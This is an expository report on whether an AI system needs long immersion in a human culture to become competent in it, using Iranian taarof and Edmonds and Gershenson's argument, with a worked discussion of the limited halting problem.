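# Whether an AI system must spend a long time learning inside a human culture before it can act as a competent member of it

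## The question and the terms it depends on

Cultural competence is the ability to behave within a particular community in ways its members accept. People acquire it over years, mostly by living among others who already have it. Computer programs now hold conversations in many languages, and researchers disagree about whether a program could acquire the same ability in less time. In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argued that a machine would have to grow into a human culture over a considerable period and keep learning afterwards. They wrote before large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, became the usual way to build conversational programs.

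A misunderstanding in Isfahan illustrates what the ability involves. Alain, a Frenchman on his first trip to Iran, had dinner with the family of a young man he had met. Afterwards the father said to him *bemoun pishemoun*, "stay with us", and Alain stayed for two weeks, which he remembers as a very good visit. Two years later, after hearing other Iranians use similar phrases, he concluded that the words had been *taarof*, the Iranian ritual politeness in which people often make offers they expect others to decline. Moallemi (2015) tells the story in *Refuser ou accepter ?*, which draws on interviews with three French people living in Iran and ten Iranians living in France, and adds that nobody can now judge how sincere the host was.

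A list of signs that an invitation is insincere seems a promising start for a machine that has to answer that father well, and one exists for American English. *Ostensible Invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) compared 72 sincere invitations with 72 insincere ones that students had witnessed or recalled. The insincere ones were mostly not lies, because both people recognised the pretence and played along with it, which let the inviter show goodwill without having to provide the dinner. Insincere inviters tended to hedge, to leave the time and place vague, and to invite people who had just overheard the plan. When the other person hesitated or declined, insincere inviters pressed the invitation again 18% of the time, compared with 74% for sincere inviters.

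A machine that followed that last rule would do badly in Shiraz. Dastpak and Mollaei (2011) sorted Persian invitations by the same scheme in *A Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Persian*. After a hesitation or refusal, sincere inviters pressed again in 72 of 84 cases (86%), and insincere ones in 52 of 74 (70%). Insistence is therefore weak evidence of sincerity in Persian, though it is nearly conclusive in English. The study is rough, and its text and tables do not always agree, but Babai Shishavan (2016) likewise found in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian* that the English signs do not always separate ritual refusals from genuine ones. One could add a Persian rule from the anthropologist William Beeman, whom Moallemi quotes, that a sincere offer will come three times and that even then it is not prudent to accept. The guest would still have to judge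 when to accept anyway.

### Culture, norms and tacit knowledge

By 1952 two anthropologists had counted more than 150 definitions of culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture and Cognitive Science* (2022). The entry settles on one by Grant Ramsey, which defines culture as information that passes between individuals or groups through their behaviour and has a lasting effect on how they behave. This definition is broad enough to cover making tea, prayer and office email, and it does not require the learner to be human.

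An older definition, by the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, is more directly about competence. He defined a society's culture as whatever one has to know or believe to "operate in a manner acceptable to its members". Geertz quotes this definition in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) in order to attack it. On Goodenough's view, describing a culture means writing out a system of rules, an "ethnographic algorithm", and anyone who followed the rules could pass for a native, physical appearance aside. Geertz objected to placing culture inside people's heads at all. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. The movements would look the same on camera, but the second is a wink because the boys share a public code in which it counts as a signal. Likewise, *bemoun pishemoun*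 can be the offer of a bed or a warm way of saying goodnight. Acceptability to members can still be the standard for competence without assuming that anybody could write the algorithm.

"A culture" also suggests a neatly bounded whole. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists such as Fredrik Barth and Jack Goody objected to this implication in the 1990s because few such wholes could be found. So the word here means the customs of a community whose members will not all agree. The community may be a country, a profession or a climbing club.

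A norm is a shared expectation, often unwritten, about how to behave in a given situation. What a norm requires can depend on small details. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on taarof with 450 short role-play scenarios. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up for coffee and offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who could look disrespectful by declining.

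People who handle such cases easily may be unable to explain how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, state in full. Cultural rules are often tacit. The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted that scholars call them implicit because "ordinary people can't tell you what they are". The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term collective tacit knowledge for the part that a community holds and that newcomers pick up by mixing with its members. Knowing how many times to refuse tea is an example, because the right number depends on what other people do. Balancing on a bicycle is also tacit, but it is not collective in this sense, since a rider alone on an island could keep the skill.

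A competent member of a culture is someone whose behaviour convinces other members that they know how things are done there, even if they sometimes make mistakes. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave people scenarios from their test that called for taarof, native Persian speakers produced the expected behaviour in 81.8% of them, heritage speakers in 60.0% and non-Iranians in 42.3%. Each group had only eleven people, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that competence comes in degrees and that the fair standard for a machine is the native speakers' score rather than 100%.

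### Knowing about a culture, behaving as its members do, and being a member

Knowing facts about a culture is different from being able to behave as its members do. Nicolas, a French teacher living in Iran and married to an Iranian, told Moallemi that when he visits people and declines fruit because he does not want any, the hosts bring him a peeled plate of it five minutes later, because they think he is only being polite. A visitor can know that Iranians decline out of politeness and still be unable to decline in a way that a host will believe.

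Being a member is a separate matter because it brings standing and obligations. CARLA's *Invitations*, a University of Minnesota page for language teachers, points out that an invitation commits the person who makes it. Babak, an Iranian student two weeks into a stay in France, suggested to a fellow student on the train that she could have lunch at his place. He meant it as taarof (ritual politeness), but she said yes, and he was ashamed for her to see the unswept room and the clothes on the chair. A machine could produce Babak's sentence, perhaps even at the right moment, but it has no home to invite her to and no reputation for hospitality to lose. Whether machines could ever have standing in a community depends partly on what people decide to grant them.

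In this report, a machine is a "competent member" of a culture if members find its conduct acceptable, whether or not it belongs among them. Competence is treated separately from belonging because a newborn belongs to a family without any competence in its customs, and a machine might have the competence without belonging.

Conduct can also be tested. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a practical test, now called the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. Sociologists, including Collins, have used the same format for two decades to study human groups, under Turing's own name for it, the imitation game. An outsider answers questions as if they belonged to the group, a real member answers them too, and a judge from the group has to say which is which. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a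 Finnish version, which a ChatGPT model passed. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, they stress that the result depends on both how fluent the imitator is and how good the judge's criteria are for telling members from outsiders. A pass therefore means that certain judges could not tell the difference over text for the length of a game.

### How a language model comes about

The first and largest stage in making a language model is pretraining. The model is given passages from a very large collection of text and predicts each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in most current models) that determine how it responds to any input. After each batch of predictions, the developer's software adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that came next more probable. The text includes etiquette guides, but also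 novels, letters and online quarrels in which people follow or break norms without remarking on it.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues did this on a small scale with Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. They paired culturally appropriate and inappropriate replies to the same scenario, then used Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. Large developers do the same with far more data, using judgements from people and other models, and also train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming.

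After developers release a model, its weights usually stop changing. It is then called a frozen model, and every user gets the same weights until the developer releases a new version. Continual learning means changing the weights repeatedly after release, ideally without losing what the model already knew.

A frozen model can still respond to new information because its output depends on the prompt, the text it receives as input, which may include instructions, documents and the conversation so far. In the Finnish experiment, the prompt gave the model the role of a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was chatting casually and might forget details or answer evasively. At each turn, the prompt also included the earlier dialogue, without the human respondent's answers, so the model could stay consistent with its own previous replies. The university's service did not use what people typed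 for further training, so the judges' questions did not alter the weights. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Developers can get around that limit to some extent with external memory, which consists of notes or records stored outside the weights and added to the prompt when they seem relevant.

### Two senses of "learning in context"

Edmonds and Gershenson say a machine would need "social learning in context", meaning the kind of learning people do as they grow up in a human society. This report calls it learning in situ, which means learning by taking part in a community's interactions while its members correct one's mistakes. Acculturation is acquiring a culture through a period of such learning; Collins calls it socialisation. Members' corrections need not be spoken. When a professor from the floor above came to her door with flowers, Maryam, an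 Iranian student in France, politely asked him in for tea. To her great surprise, he came in. The bed was unmade and there were papers everywhere. By the time she had put the kettle on he had understood, and he got up to leave.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar term, "in-context learning", for something much narrower. It means that a model adapts to what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried this, by putting twelve worked examples of taarof, one for each topic in their test, before the scenario that the model had to answer. The examples can influence that answer, but the model is unchanged once they are removed, whereas Maryam's professor presumably remembered the lesson.

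Learning in situ and in-context learning can overlap. Suppose an Iranian user tells a model that it has just accepted an offer it should have declined, and the model handles the next offer better. As in learning in situ, a member of the community has corrected the model during a real exchange, but the model's weights haven't changed and the improvement may be lost when the conversation ends. Such cases count as in-context learning here. Whether a large amount of in-context learning, with an external memory to keep the corrections, could substitute for acculturation is an empirical question.

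### Four separate questions

Whether a machine must spend a long time inside a culture is several questions, which could have different answers. One is whether designers can build the knowledge in. Goodenough's algorithm would be the purest case, a complete set of rules that someone writes down and a machine follows. Gohari Sadr and colleagues think taarof is particularly hard to encode in explicit rules, since Persian speakers learn it through years of immersion and social feedback. Even if nobody can write the rules, language models could still acquire the knowledge, because nobody writes their weights by hand.

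If the knowledge has to be learned, must the learner take part in the culture? Alain learned from hearing Iranians talk to one another and to him. A model in pretraining reads a vast amount of what people have written to one another but takes no part in those exchanges. A culture's writing may contain enough to learn from, or something essential may come only from taking part, for example by making an offer and watching the other person's face.

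Even among people, the time needed to learn varies with what there is to learn and how quickly mistakes become apparent. Alain needed two years to understand one phrase, while the professor needed a few minutes to understand one invitation. People may take years to learn a culture because the material is difficult, or only because one person can meet other people at a limited pace.

The learning may also never be finished. Moallemi notes that taarof is changing, especially among younger Iranians, so a machine with fixed knowledge could fall behind. Edmonds and Gershenson foresaw this problem for a "compiled" system, which stores the results of earlier learning and learns no more. People can fall behind too. Nima, another of Moallemi's interviewees, went home to Iran after a few years in France, and his parents found him rude because he had stopped doing taarof and simply said what he wanted.

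## The argument that a machine must grow into a culture

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) included a plan for passing his test in the paper that introduced it. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

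Turing's quicker method was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth would be simple, like a new notebook with many blank sheets. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter could change it and try again.

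In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a machine with an incomplete program and two special inputs. Proudfoot's *Child machines* explains that a "pain" signal cancelled a tentative line of the program and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. Turing tried teaching the machine with pencil and paper, but was disappointed by how slowly it learned. Two years later he argued that rewards and punishments carry too little information for a teacher to rely on them alone. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. He concluded that the teacher also needs a language. He took the education of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that the channel matters little so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

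The word "education" is significant because education, unlike a seedling's growth, comes from other people, who teach different things in different places. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, reads Turing as treating intelligence as a potential that shows in behaviour only after gradual exposure to an environment. On that reading, passing the test requires the behaviour of one particular community. Speaking English similarly shows that a person has the capacity for language, but it is only one way to show it.

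It is less clear how much human company the machine would need. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that a man in isolation develops no intellectual power and must spend roughly his first twenty years absorbing the techniques of the people around him. Yet he dropped the idea of a robot that could roam the countryside and find things out for itself because he thought it too slow and impracticable. In 1950 he joked that if the machine went to school, the other children would make excessive fun of it. Edmonds and Gershenson repeat the joke to support acculturation, but Turing used it as a reason to teach the machine privately instead of sending it to school. His work therefore better supports the view that a machine should learn than the view that it should live among people.

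Some roboticists later took the second view literally. In the 1990s many people helped to train Cog, a robot with a head, torso and arms, to reach for objects and play with toys. Diego-san, a robot toddler, learned to reach for things and move them to its mouth. Proudfoot describes the goal of this field, developmental robotics, as a robot that acquires an infant's social intelligence in the way infants do. The skills these robots learned fall far short of the cultural knowledge needed to answer an Iranian host.

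### Training in situ

Bruce Edmonds, who works on computer models of social systems in Manchester, argued that the method Turing had found convenient was necessary. In *The Constructability of Artificial Intelligence (as defined by the Turing Test)* (1999, published in a journal in 2000), Edmonds argued that nobody was likely to design a machine "off-line" that could enter into normal human social life, and that it would need a considerable period of training within society.

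The argument starts from the length of the Turing test. Turing's prediction about the test gave the judge five minutes of questioning. Edmonds thought it unclear how long the test was meant to last, and pointed out that one conversation is much easier to fake than an acquaintance. He therefore proposed a long-term Turing test, in which the conversations continue over a reasonable period and both parties deal with the rest of the world in between. The judge can then return with new questions and check old answers against what has happened since. In passages quoted at length in *Re: Edmonds: Constructibility of AI* (Basto, 2001), Edmonds says that besides language and reasoning, a candidate would need a believable past, social conventions, a culture, and even a self organised somewhat like a human one. A machine could not derive most of this from general principles, because it is specific to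 one species and its societies.

Edmonds argued that a program can exist without there being any planned way to arrive at it, and he used a version of Turing's halting problem to prove the general point. So even if a brain, which can pass the test, is equivalent to some computer program, it does not follow that somebody could write that program. He proposed designing part of the machine and leaving the rest to learning or evolution. The machine would go into the culture it had to master, as a language student goes abroad, and its success or failure with people would guide the changes.

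Basto, a student at the University of Southampton, objected that whatever a person has learned by a given moment must be encoded somehow in the brain. If someone could reproduce that state, however hard that might be, the copy would have the competence without the history of learning it. Edmonds could fairly answer that copying a brain is different from designing one, since the original person still had to do the learning. But the objection means he has shown at most that somebody or something had to learn the culture, and a second machine could start with what the first had learned.

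Edmonds (2008) went further in *The social embedding of intelligence*. He claimed that a machine could pass the Turing test over any extended time only if it were embedded in society, where it would have to develop free will, emotion, empathy and self-modelling. Designers would supply "hooks", his term for the basic processes from which each ability could grow during a long acculturation.

Edmonds's treatment of free will gives the best idea of what a hook might be. He uses the term in a practical sense, to mean that other people cannot fully predict what the machine will do but can see afterwards how the action served its goals. The machine would hold a changing population of strategies, keeping those that advanced its goals and discarding those that its rivals could predict. The procedures for producing new strategies would evolve too. The machine would also learn models of what its actions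 lead to and use the most accurate one to choose among strategies. Its peers would be doing the same. Since a strategy that nobody else could understand would look irrational, Edmonds suggests that the society should jointly develop the language in which its members form their strategies.

Edmonds called these proposals highly speculative and said that researchers had tested only parts of them. In one such test, a 1994 experiment by Jannink, one population of programs evolved to predict the outputs of another, which evolved to be hard to predict. However, a society made up only of programs might acquire free will in Edmonds's sense without learning human customs, such as how often to refuse tea. To learn those customs, the programs would need some humans among their peers or some other way to acquire them.

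### The social intelligence hypothesis

Edmonds and Gershenson base their view that society matters so much on a theory of human evolution called the social intelligence hypothesis. It holds that the human brain's main advantage was that it let people live in groups that coordinate and build up shared knowledge. Such a group can learn to live in the tundra or the Kalahari, where its members would have little chance alone. On this view, other displays of intelligence are by-products. Edmonds and Gershenson write that the selective advantage comes from belonging to a society that invents chess and talks about it, rather than from being able to play.

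An older, related hypothesis, known as Machiavellian intelligence, puts more weight on competition. It holds that primates that were good at forming alliances and outwitting one another drove an arms race in intelligence. Edmonds's design for free will, in which rivals try to predict each other, draws more on this competitive account. The 2012 argument depends on the cooperative one, because a talent for bluffing would not by itself explain why someone has to absorb a community's habits.

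The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s that individual intelligence develops only within a social and cultural setting, according to *Social Situatedness*, an overview of his work. In *The Contribution of Society to the Construction of Individual Intelligence*, Edmonds and Dautenhahn (1998) drew support for this idea from how children learn language, the complexity of societies, people's need to reflect on themselves, and autism. Edmonds also cited the Wild Boy of Aveyron, a child who turned up in southern France around 1800 after apparently living without people, as evidence that someone who doesn't learn language at the right age would almost certainly fail a long-term test. The case supports the need for contact with people at some stage, but it cannot separate the effect of taking part in a community from the effect of hearing its language.

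The evidence from autism fits Edmonds's argument less well than he allowed. He observed that some autistic people show high intelligence outside social matters but have great difficulty with other people, and concluded that social intelligence is critical to human survival and inseparable from other kinds of intelligence. But if someone can be very good at mathematics and poor at small talk, the two abilities are at least partly separable. Many researchers would now also find his description too bleak, and plenty of autistic people live independently.

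Biologists disagree about the evolutionary claim. Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. Supporters of an ecological explanation reply that finding food could have driven brain growth instead, because an animal that lives on fruit has to remember where scattered trees are and when each will ripen. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The two pressures may well have acted together, and neither comparison is specifically about humans.

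Another rival view, which doesn't rely on evolution, treats social skill as general intelligence applied to people. Edmonds and Gershenson reject it because they think general intelligence is impossible, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorems. These show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can excel only on the class of problems it suits, and they think human intelligence suits life in groups. But the average includes imaginary worlds without any pattern, and human cultures are a tiny and rather orderly part of what is mathematically possible. The theorems also don't determine how a learner comes to suit those cultures.

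Even if the hypothesis is right about people, it may not apply to machines. It explains why human brains are good at learning from a group. Machines did not inherit those brains, and they have already acquired some of the abilities in a different order. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997 without belonging to a society that discusses chess.

### The argument in five premises

Edmonds and Gershenson do not number their steps, but their argument comes to this:

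1. To pass as human over a long time, a machine needs a huge body of knowledge that is specific to human contexts.
2. Nobody can design that body of knowledge in advance.
3. So the machine has to learn it.
4. It has to learn it by taking part in a human society, over a considerable period.
5. A compiled system, having stopped learning, may pass a short test but will fail a prolonged one.

The opening premise is plausible, but passing as human is a stricter standard than cultural competence. To pass, a machine must have a believable childhood to talk about and must make ordinary mistakes. Kabbach uses the example of spelling, which real people never get quite perfect. A machine with flawless spelling and no childhood might be recognized as a machine at once and still handle an Iranian invitation well. Hosts often accept foreigners they would never mistake for compatriots. If the argument succeeds,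 it shows what a machine needs to pass as human, and a competent member of a culture might need less.

Turing had already conceded part of the point about design when he agreed that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. Even traffic lights might, through some fault, show red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if pinched. A machine needs only laws of behaviour, so the failure of etiquette books to cover every case doesn't prove that nobody could build a well-mannered machine. Edmonds and Gershenson offer a separate proof, about a limited version of the halting problem, that some things can be learned but not designed.

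Suppose that proof or some other consideration does rule out design. The machine must then learn, provided that "learn" covers every way of getting the knowledge other than having a designer put it in. That includes growing up in a family, but also reading, eavesdropping, watching films and inheriting the results of another machine's learning.

### From learning to taking part

Only the first of those involves taking part in a society. Concluding that the machine must take part because it must learn requires a further premise, that no other source will supply the knowledge. The 2012 paper does not argue for this premise separately. It infers from the social intelligence hypothesis that a considerable period of acculturation is necessary, but that hypothesis is about why human brains evolved and cannot rule out other sources for a machine.

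Edmonds had stated the missing premise four years earlier. He wrote that being embedded in society is "the only way" for an entity to get the contingent, context-dependent information it needs to pass as human. He compared the entity to an immigrant who prepares by reading books about a country. The immigrant will not pass as a native on arrival, and according to Edmonds, doing so takes decades of immersion. Even learning to get on with the locals takes years, and it would take longer if the immigrant had not already learned one human culture.

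The comparison is persuasive about immigrants, but it does not show why reading fails to prepare them. They may have read too little of the right material, since a person can read only so many books before leaving, and books about a country are a small and rather formal selection of what its people write. Reading may also be the wrong kind of learning, and the premise depends on this second explanation.

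Harry Collins reached a similar position through his work on tacit knowledge. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) said that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test without some means of embedding it in "lived social life", and that nobody knew how to do this. He thought the machine would need only a minimal body, so embedding mainly meant contact with people.

It is unclear how much contact with the world is enough. Edmonds's long-term test requires interaction with the rest of the world between conversations, and Crisp (2001), in *Edmonds: Constructibility of AI*, asked whether that meant sensing and acting in the world or could include reading a newspaper. If reading a newspaper is enough, the machine only has to keep up with events rather than take part in them; otherwise, defenders of the requirement have to explain what a newspaper reader is missing.

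Language models make this a practical question. Because they learn from text without taking part in a culture, they are consistent with the first three steps of Edmonds and Gershenson's argument and seem to bypass the fourth. Whether they do bypass it depends on how competent they turn out to be, which the argument alone can't settle.

The phrase "over a considerable period" needs separate support. Even if a machine can learn certain things only from people's reactions to what it does, it would not follow that it needs twenty years, because one program can hold thousands of conversations at the same time. A machine would have to learn as slowly as a child only if some of the learning had to happen in sequence, as when someone has to earn a neighbour's trust before seeing how the family behaves in private. Even then, if Basto is right about copying, only one machine would have to go through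 the process.

### Why a compiled system is a separate problem

Edmonds and Gershenson accept that someone could "compile" learned knowledge into a fixed program. They object that the program would then have stopped learning, while a conversation keeps adding to what its participants must know. For example, if a judge mentions a sick brother on Monday, a competent acquaintance will ask about him on Thursday. Edmonds and Gershenson compare the fixed program to a person who can no longer form new memories and who seems normal only for a while.

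That weakness does not depend on how the machine got its knowledge. A robot could grow up in Shiraz for twenty years, among relatives who correct it, and then have its memory fixed for good. Despite all that acculturation, it would still forget the sick brother. A program that has never taken part in the culture could read the day's news and messages every night and update itself. It may lack something that only taking part provides, but it is not a compiled system. Either claim could therefore be true without the other.

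Sloss (2001), in *Re: Edmonds: Constructibility of AI*, gave a domestic example of the second problem. A caring robot, built to be kind and avoid arguments at all times, meets someone who finds its manner patronising. If the robot can't learn, it will go on being patronising at every visit, whether its kindness came from a programmer, a library or a loving home.

The two claims also need different tests. The Finnish experiment in which a ChatGPT model passed is some evidence that a machine can get through a single game without having lived in the country. It is little evidence of how a machine would do in a test lasting months, and Segersven and Henttonen ask whether the same model would pass in other social worlds. One could test whether a machine must take part in a culture by comparing systems that learned only from text with systems that also learned among people. Testing whether it must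 keep learning would mean stopping one system's learning and testing it again later.

### Would the result still be artificial?

Edmonds also concluded that a machine produced by his immersion method might hardly count as artificial. He imagined scientists assembling a human embryo molecule by molecule and implanting it in a woman's womb, with the child then being born and growing up in the ordinary way. As an adult, this person would certainly pass the long-term test, and Edmonds asked how artificial that person's intelligence would be. He thought the same doubt applied to a machine whose intelligence came mostly from the society it had learned in, particularly if learning had left little of its original structure.

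The embryo example makes the question look easier than it is, because an embryo grows into a human being and nobody would call a human being artificial. A machine brought up in the same household would still have a manufactured body or run on manufactured chips. Basto replied that a system could have natural intelligence on an artificial infrastructure, and that the puzzle depends on a definition of "artificial" that Edmonds never gives. Sloss likewise separated the structure from what it learns, and added that going to school doesn't make people artificial.

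Edmonds's remark doesn't match ordinary usage, since people readily call language models artificial intelligence even though the models' knowledge comes from human writing. The remark makes better sense as a point about authorship. If a machine learns its manners from a community, its makers can't claim to have worked those manners out, and they may not be able to explain them either. Turing expected that the teacher of his child machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Sloss thought this would defeat the purpose of building such a machine. If only a machine that lives and learns as people do can pass, its makers will have created another intelligent being without understanding intelligence any better.

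## Whether cultural knowledge can be designed in advance

Edmonds and Gershenson claim that nobody can design a culture's knowledge into a machine, citing a proof that programs can learn some things that no program can design. The proof is short and, after two small repairs, correct, but it concerns programs that run forever, and how it applies to customs is less clear. The practical evidence is more useful, because one team spent about forty years trying to write down common knowledge.

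### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will halt, but one that counts up from ten and stops at zero never will. These two are easy to tell apart, but in general the only obvious test is to run the program and wait. Waiting can show that a program halts but not that it never will, because a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next.

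Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. If such a halting checker existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the number of any program as its input and checks whether that program halts when given its own number. If the checker answers yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it answers no, the contrary program halts at once. When the contrary program is given its own number, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker answers, so no checker can be right about every case.

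The result is about a single method that has to work for all programs. A computability text from Harvey Mudd College points out that the difficulty is not in answering the question for one specific machine. A person may well be able to work out the answer for any one program, as with the two programs that count.

### A table that exists but is hard to find

Edmonds and Gershenson shrink the question to a finite size. Number all possible programs in some fixed order, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and choose a whole number *n*. The limited halting problem for *n* is to say which of the first *n* programs halt on which of the inputs from 1 to *n*. The answer is a square table with a row for each program and a column for each input. The cell in row *i* and column *j* contains 1 if program P*i* halts on input *j*, and 0 if it runs forever. (Their paper numbers the columns from 0 to *n* − 1, but the proof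 needs an input equal to *n*, so rows and columns should both run from 1 to *n*.)

Every such table exists and is finite, so there is a program that stores it and looks up the answers, even if nobody knows what the entries are. With *n* = 2, the table has four cells, so there are 16 ways to fill it in. Someone could write a small program for each, and one of the 16 would be correct, but it would be hard to tell which.

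### Learning the table

Edmonds and Gershenson define "learning" narrowly. Their learner is a program with a model, which is a body of data about some target. The program repeatedly receives information from the target and revises the model. No revision may make the model worse, and after finitely many revisions the model must be as good as it can get. They admit that this excludes some familiar kinds of learning, in which the learner sometimes gets worse.

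For the halting table, the learner works like this:

1. Draw an *n* × *n* table and put 0 in every cell.
2. Set the step limit *s* to 1.
3. For each cell, run the row's program on the column's input for *s* steps. If it halts within that limit, change the cell to 1.
4. Raise *s* by 1 and go back to step 3.

The published listing leaves out the instruction to increase *s*. As printed, it would repeatedly run each program for a single step and miss every program that needs more than one. The omission is surely a mistake, because the explanation after the listing only makes sense if *s* increases.

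The procedure works because any program that halts does so after a finite number of steps. When *s* reaches that number, its cell changes from 0 to 1 and never changes back. The cells for programs that run forever correctly stay at 0. Since there are only *n*² cells, one of the halting programs must be the slowest, and the whole table is right once *s* reaches that program's running time.

Suppose *n* = 2, P1 halts on input 1 after 3 steps but runs forever on input 2, and P2 halts on input 1 after 5 steps and on input 2 after 1,000. The table then develops as follows.

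| Step limit *s* | P1 on input 1 | P1 on input 2 | P2 on input 1 | P2 on input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 999 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 and after | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *s* is 999, the table contains two zeros, and an observer can't tell which is permanent and which is about to change. The table becomes correct at 1,000, but the observer can't tell that either, because as far as they know, P1 might still halt on input 2 later.

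### Why no program can design every table

Suppose there were a general design method, meaning a program that takes any *n* and, after a finite time, delivers a program containing the correct table for that *n*. Anyone could use it to solve the full halting problem. To find out whether P7 halts on input 12, they would set *n* to 12, the larger of the two numbers, run the method, and look up row 7, column 12. The same steps would work for any program and input. Turing proved that no program can solve the full halting problem, so the design method cannot exist.

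A single learner can therefore eventually reach the right table whatever *n* is, but no program can produce the right table for every *n* and then stop. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that learning is different from computation.

### What the proof has to do with culture

The learner in this proof is also a designed program, only a few lines long. It succeeds because it is allowed to revise its table forever, while the design method has to finish and output its table. If designers could also submit programs that never finish, they could submit the learner. If the learner had to stop and declare its table final, it would fail for some values of *n* too.

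Edmonds and Gershenson expected that formalists might make this complaint. They reply that the difference between a program that halts and a process that continues is "at the crux of the matter". That distinction is valid, and it matters for machines that stop learning. But a designer can build either kind of program, so it doesn't separate designing from learning. They also say that learning changes a computational process in ways nobody has defined in advance. Their example doesn't fit that description, since the program and the value of *n* determine every change to the table before the first step.

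Logicians had studied procedures of this sort long before. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times and its last answer was taken as correct. In general, nobody can tell whether the machine's latest answer is its last. E. Mark Gold published a similar theory in the same journal issue, and according to Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion*, Gold regarded identifying a function in this way as a model of inductive thought.

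This method, called computing in the limit, settles more questions than ordinary computing does. By a standard theorem, the Limit Lemma, it can settle a yes-or-no question about numbers exactly when both the "yes" and the "no" can take the form "there is a number *a* such that, for every number *b*, a certain condition holds", with a condition that a program can check. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (2025) credits the theorem to the logician Joseph Shoenfield. Halting is among the easier questions of this kind because each cell of the table changes at most once, so the whole table changes at most *n*² times. A small hint would remove the uncertainty. If someone told the learner that exactly three of the four cells in the example would end up as 1, it could stop at step 1,000 with a table that was certain to be right.

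Putnam's description resembles the position of a newcomer in a culture. He called such questions decidable by "empirical" means, because anyone who always trusts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right, without ever being sure of it. Alain, the French visitor to Isfahan, reinterpreted his host's invitation after two years, and he can't be certain that he is right now. The resemblance is limited because customs, unlike the halting table, change while someone is learning them, so the learner has no guarantee of ever reaching the point where he stops making mistakes.

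The learner in the proof also doesn't need other people, since it gets its information by running the programs itself and nobody corrects it. If the proof did show that a machine has to learn manners, it would equally suggest that the machine could learn them alone.

The proof rules out a method that works for all values of *n*, but it doesn't rule out finding the table for *n* = 2 or some other particular *n*. In the earlier version of the argument, which Crisp quotes, Edmonds says that any given method of constructing programs will fail at some *n*, although the program it should have constructed exists. A different method might succeed at that *n*. A designer who wants a machine to behave well in present-day Isfahan has one very large case to solve, and nothing in the proof suggests that it is impossible. Edmonds added that the argument leaves room for methods that use random input, and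 in the abstract of the same paper took this as a reason to look to processes such as evolution.

The proof is a good answer to the argument that a program for human conduct must exist, so somebody must be able to write it, but it gives no particular reason to believe that nobody can write one.

### No Free Lunch

The other mathematics that Edmonds and Gershenson use, the No Free Lunch theorems from a 1996 paper by David Wolpert, has a similar weakness. To illustrate the idea behind the theorems, suppose a guest will receive three invitations, each sincere or insincere, and knows whether the first two were sincere. Of the eight possible sequences, two remain, and the third invitation is sincere in one and insincere in the other. If all eight sequences count equally, a guest who expects the third invitation to be like the others will do no better, on average, than one who expects the opposite.

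In real life the first guest usually does better, because real hosts have habits. The expectation that hosts have habits could come from evolution, earlier learning or a designer. The theorems apply equally to a machine that grows up in a family and one that learns from a database. If they support either side, they support the designer's, because they imply that a learner with nothing built in would make no progress.

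### Rules for applying rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against the idea that cultural knowledge can be designed in advance. He said that a rule for everyday conduct holds only if other things are equal, and that nobody can list all the other things. Whoever applies the rule must therefore recognise whether the situation is normal. If that takes another rule, that rule will have exceptions too and need a third. Dreyfus thought that people don't need an endless series of rules because they have a practical familiarity with situations, which is not itself a rule and comes from having bodies, needs and an upbringing.

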